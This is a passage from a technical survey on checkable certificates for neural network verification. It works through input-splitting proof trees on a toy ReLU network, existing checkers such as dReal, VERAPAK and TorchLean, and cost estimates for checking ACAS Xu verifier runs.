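| [3/4, 1] | [0.75, 2] | [−0.25, 1] | 0.75 − 1 = −0.25 |

The search would never finish if it cut only y, because the piece that contains y = 0 keeps the bound −1 however thin it gets. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) notes that cuts in different dimensions can improve the bound by very different amounts. The simplest rule it describes, which always cuts the longest side, produces six leaves here if it cuts x when the sides are equal. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) proposes trying a cut in every dimension and comparing the resulting bounds. That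 rule would choose x immediately. With five inputs it computes ten bounds for every cut, but only the search has to compute them, because the checker just follows the cuts the search chose.

Activation splitting suits this network better. Splitting on the sign of x − y gives f = 2y in one case and f = x + y in the other, and both are at least 0. Input splitting with interval bounds can't prove this, because the lower bound on any leaf that touches y = 0 is minus the width of the leaf's x range.

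### The tree and its three tests

The certificate names the network, the claim f > −0.3 and the starting box, followed by the tree:

- [0, 1] × [0, 1]: cut x at 1/2
  - x in [0, 1/2]: cut x at 1/4
    - x in [0, 1/4]: leaf
    - x in [1/4, 1/2]: leaf
  - x in [1/2, 1]: cut x at 3/4
    - x in [1/2, 3/4]: leaf
    - x in [3/4, 1]: leaf

If every cut is at the midpoint, the file only has to store the list "x, x, leaf, leaf, x, leaf, leaf". The checker can work out the boxes from this list and the starting box, as in the Kepler and hyperbolic-manifold proofs. It then applies three tests:

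1. **Right starting box.** The network, the box and the claim must be the ones the user asked about. A valid tree for [0, 1/2] × [0, 1] would pass the other two tests and leave half the square unproved. Marabou's checker begins in the same way, by comparing the root of the proof with the original query, as Isac and colleagues explain.
2. **Full coverage.** Every cut must have an entry for both halves, and the list must end exactly when no half is left over. If someone deletes a leaf, the list ends too early and the checker rejects it.
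3. **Valid leaf bounds.** The checker computes the lower bound at each leaf with outward rounding and requires it to exceed −0.3. In place of −0.3, which has no exact binary form, it uses a machine number slightly above it.

The leaves in this example need no data. With the linear bounds of verifiers such as CROWN, a leaf can also store the straight line that replaces each undecided ReLU. On the whole square, x − y runs from −1 to 1 and ReLU(x − y) is at most ½(x − y + 1), so f ≥ ½x + 1.5y − ½ ≥ −0.5. Three leaves are enough with linear bounds like this: the right half of the square, where the bound is about −0.17, and the two left quarters, where it is −0.2 and −0.15.

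Checking a line does not depend on how the search chose it. ReLU is convex, so a line that is on or above its graph at both ends of a range is also on or above it in between. The checker can therefore validate each line with two comparisons, provided that it has computed or confirmed the range itself.

### Programs that perform parts of the check

The solver dReal comes close to passing all three tests, but it works on general formulas over the real numbers instead of networks. It splits boxes and discards the parts where a constraint cannot hold. Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014), in *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions*, convert such a run into a proof tree in which each leaf is a claim that a constraint fails throughout a small box. A separate checker tests these claims with reliable interval arithmetic. If the tree is too coarse, the solver produces a more detailed one. These proof trees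 established many of the Kepler inequalities, but the checker could not confirm every answer because some basic facts about nonlinear functions were hard to validate.

Gao and colleagues wanted such proofs for a practical reason. With upward rounding, the standard C library of a widely used Linux system returned a value above 10⁵³ for the sine of −2.437592, whose true value is about −0.65. A checker for ReLU networks avoids this danger because it needs only addition, multiplication and comparison, but a checker for tanh networks would face it again.

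The closest match to the coverage test is a proof about the cutting procedure in VERAPAK. This verifier cuts the input box and passes the pieces to other programs, which try to prove them safe or find counterexamples. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) modelled the cutting in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic prover. They proved that the pieces cover the original box and stay inside it, and that the main loop ends even if the other programs never reach a verdict. The proof holds for every run of the model, so no certificate has to prove coverage again. It assumes that the other programs are correct.

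The model uses exact real numbers, but VERAPAK runs in Python with floating-point numbers, which can leave gaps between slices. As printed, the procedure computes the lower end of each slice as a multiple of the slice width, then adds one width to get the upper end. Suppose it cuts [0, 1] into ten slices in double precision. One slice ends at the machine number just below 0.6, and the next begins at the machine number just above 0.6. No double-precision input lies between them, but the real number 0.6 does, so the slices do not cover the whole interval. A checker can prevent such gaps by computing each cut point once and using it for both neighbours. Davis and colleagues try to catch differences between the model and the code by running the Python program on many generated boxes and checking whether the results meet the proved conditions.

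Lean can already check some leaf bounds. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines networks inside Lean and checks interval and linear bounds against that definition, including bounds from outside programs. On 30 queries about classifiers of handwritten digits, the bounds computed in Lean proved 6, while an outside program with stronger bounds proved 13. The outside results become trusted only after Lean replays them. This experiment used Lean's ordinary floating-point numbers, whose arithmetic Lean's kernel cannot check, so the correctness of rounding had to be assumed. Branch-and-bound inside Lean was still under development, so checking a tree of boxes would need additional code.

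The Imandra checker for Marabou's proofs and Gokavarapu's untested design also allow input splits, but their leaves need multipliers instead of recomputed bounds.

### The cost for ACAS Xu

The time needed to check a tree is roughly the number of leaves times the time needed to compute one bound. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are a good test case because they have only five inputs. One query that Cordeiro and colleagues describe is whether the network can advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

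*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) reports how many boxes α,β-CROWN needed for these networks when it cut the inputs. It verified 138 queries in 280.51 seconds with 7,154,387 subproblems, an average of about 52,000 per query. If this count includes boxes that the verifier later cut, at least half of them are leaves. The mathematical proofs had trees of similar or larger size:

| Problem | Variables | Boxes |
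|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, average query | 5 | at most 52,000 leaves |
| Noperthedron, Lean proof | 5 | 212,601 leaves |
| Hyperbolic 3-manifolds | 6 | about 930 million |
| Arc covers, lower bound | 9 | 526,164 leaves |

The number of boxes is therefore no obstacle, but computing each bound takes more arithmetic than evaluating most of the formulas in those proofs. According to *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), an ACAS Xu network has 13,305 parameters. About 13,000 of these are weights. Interval arithmetic uses one multiplication and one addition per weight for each end of the interval, or about 52,000 operations.

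Interval bounds are looser than those α,β-CROWN used, so a checker limited to them would need many more leaves. Linear bounds take more computation than interval bounds. To bound a layer's neurons in terms of the inputs, CROWN works backwards through the earlier layers, mostly by multiplying matrices. For an ACAS Xu network, this takes about 20 products of 50-by-50 matrices. Each product requires 125,000 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of roughly 5 million operations per box.

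Checking all 7.15 million boxes would take about 3.6 × 10¹³ operations. At a billion operations per second, one processor core would need about ten hours, or a little over four minutes per query. Checking only the leaves might halve this. If a formal check were 500 times slower, as it was for the Kepler inequalities, the 138 queries would take about 5,000 processor-hours, or 36 hours each. A compiled checker with a correctness proof, like Immler's solver, would probably be much faster. These are rough estimates, because nobody has run such a checker on ACAS Xu.

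If the file contains only the cuts, the trees for all 138 queries would take up about 7 megabytes at one byte per entry. Storing the range of every hidden neuron at every leaf would save some computation, but at 300 neurons and 16 bytes per range, it would take about 17 gigabytes for 3.6 million leaves. Recomputing the ranges is the better choice here.

### Fewer boxes through clipping

*Clip-and-Verify* reduces the number of boxes by using bounds that prove the claim on only part of a box. In the two-input example, the linear bound on the whole square is ½x + 1.5y − ½. It exceeds −0.3 wherever x + 3y is above 0.4, so the claim remains unproved only on the triangle where x + 3y is at most 0.4. The program encloses this triangle in the box [0, 0.4] × [0, 0.134]. A new linear bound on that box is about −0.1, which completes the proof. This takes two bounds, whereas the search with linear bounds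 and cuts alone needed five.

On ACAS Xu, this form of clipping reduced the number of subproblems from 7.15 million to 3.12 million. A stronger form, which also uses such linear conditions to tighten the ranges of hidden neurons, needed 1.53 million, about 11,000 per query. Both forms verified 139 queries, one more than α,β-CROWN without clipping.

A certificate for a proof that uses clipping has to justify the parts removed from each box. It would store the linear bound for each clipped box, and the checker would confirm that the bound is correct and that the smaller box contains every point where the bound fails to prove the claim. The coverage test then depends on correct leaf arithmetic, whereas for plain cuts it is only bookkeeping, but there are far fewer boxes to check.

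The stronger form can make the search slower. On a set of queries about networks used in computer systems, it halved the number of boxes but increased the running time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. The slower search could still be worthwhile if many people check the certificate, because the search runs only once.

Some control problems remain very large even with clipping. For a model of a drone moving in two dimensions, the stronger form of clipping took almost 22 hours and produced 1.1 billion subproblems, more than the hyperbolic-manifold proof had boxes. α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish within three days.

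### Many inputs and changing weights

ACAS Xu resembles the mathematical proofs because it has only five inputs. Halving the range of every input gives 32 pieces. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and halving the range of every pixel would give about 10²³⁶ pieces. A verifier can split only a few of the ranges, but this barely improves the bound if many pixels each affect the output a little. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) calls input splitting inefficient for such networks and uses only activation splits. For image classifiers, the certificates with multipliers that Marabou produces are therefore a better model than the trees from the Kepler proof.

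The formulas in a theorem also stay the same, which justified the Kepler project's slow formal check of its inequalities. But a network's certificate applies only to one set of weights. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a method for controllers that alternates between training and verification, so the weights change after every failed attempt. Formally checking every intermediate network would be wasteful, since only the final one is deployed.

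An old tree can still be useful after retraining. Suppose new weights change the example to ReLU(x + y) − 1.08 × ReLU(x − y). The claim f > −0.3 remains true, but the four leaf bounds become −0.27, −0.29, −0.31 and −0.33, so the checker accepts the first two leaves and rejects the others. Cutting each rejected leaf in half gives bounds of at least −0.205, so the new tree has six leaves and keeps all the old cuts. If retraining changes the network only slightly, the old tree may need few repairs, but the checker must recompute every leaf's bound because each depends on the weights.

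The code for computing bounds is also reusable. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) generate a program for a given network architecture that works for any weights and any input box. On a benchmark of drone controllers, the program processed a median of 6.27 million boxes per second. A search using it solved all 80 queries within 19 seconds, whereas the same search with the library auto_LiRPA solved 12 within 25 seconds. Singh and colleagues prove that, in exact arithmetic, the generated program computes the same bounds as the general one. The generated program could make the search very fast, but a rigorous checker would still need outward rounding.

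### Where each safeguard works best

Comparing independent tools takes the least work, and it works well on ACAS Xu. According to *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, 139 of the benchmark's 186 queries have no counterexample. *Clip-and-Verify* reports that nnenum verified 139 queries, NeuralSAT 138, PyRAT 137, and Marabou and CORA 134 each. Agreement is stronger evidence if the tools reason differently. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) classifies verifiers by the kind of evidence they construct, such as a cut-up domain or a proof that no combination of neuron states is consistent with a violation, so a user can compare tools from different classes. But agreement requires at least two tools that can solve the query. On a larger version of the drone problem, only the stronger form of clipping finished within three days, so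 there was no second answer to compare.

A verifier with a correctness proof is the best choice for verifying thousands of networks, or the same network after every retraining, because nobody has to store or check a tree for each run. The proof can also guarantee that the program ends, as Davis and colleagues proved for VERAPAK's model. A certificate cannot guarantee this because it exists only after a successful search. But the fastest verifiers run on graphics processors and change often, so the proof would be hard to keep up to date.

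A verified checker is most useful for a small controller whose weights are final. The checker can then take hours, because it runs only once before the controller goes into use. ACAS Xu is a nearly perfect example. The checker's theorem would still be about real numbers, and someone would still have to confirm that the network in the certificate is the one in the aircraft.

To cover the deployed machine as well as real arithmetic, a proof needs a bound on the network's own rounding error, like the one Murray developed for fully connected ReLU networks. Such a bound would be easy to add to an input-split certificate. If rounding can change the output by at most 0.01 anywhere in the starting box, the same limit holds in every smaller box, so the checker needs to compute it only once. In the example, every leaf has a lower bound of −0.25, so the machine's output is at least −0.26 and the claim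 still holds. The search can allow for rounding by aiming for −0.29 instead of −0.3.

Murray's method covers networks like those in ACAS Xu, and their short sums should keep the allowance small. It bounds the error within a given distance of one input, and a ball around the centre of the starting box would cover the whole box. Nobody appears to have combined the two methods. The alternative is to model the machine's arithmetic exactly, which is far slower. In one experiment by George and colleagues, a computation that took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python took about 1,212 seconds with a bit-by-bit model of single-precision arithmetic in Lean.
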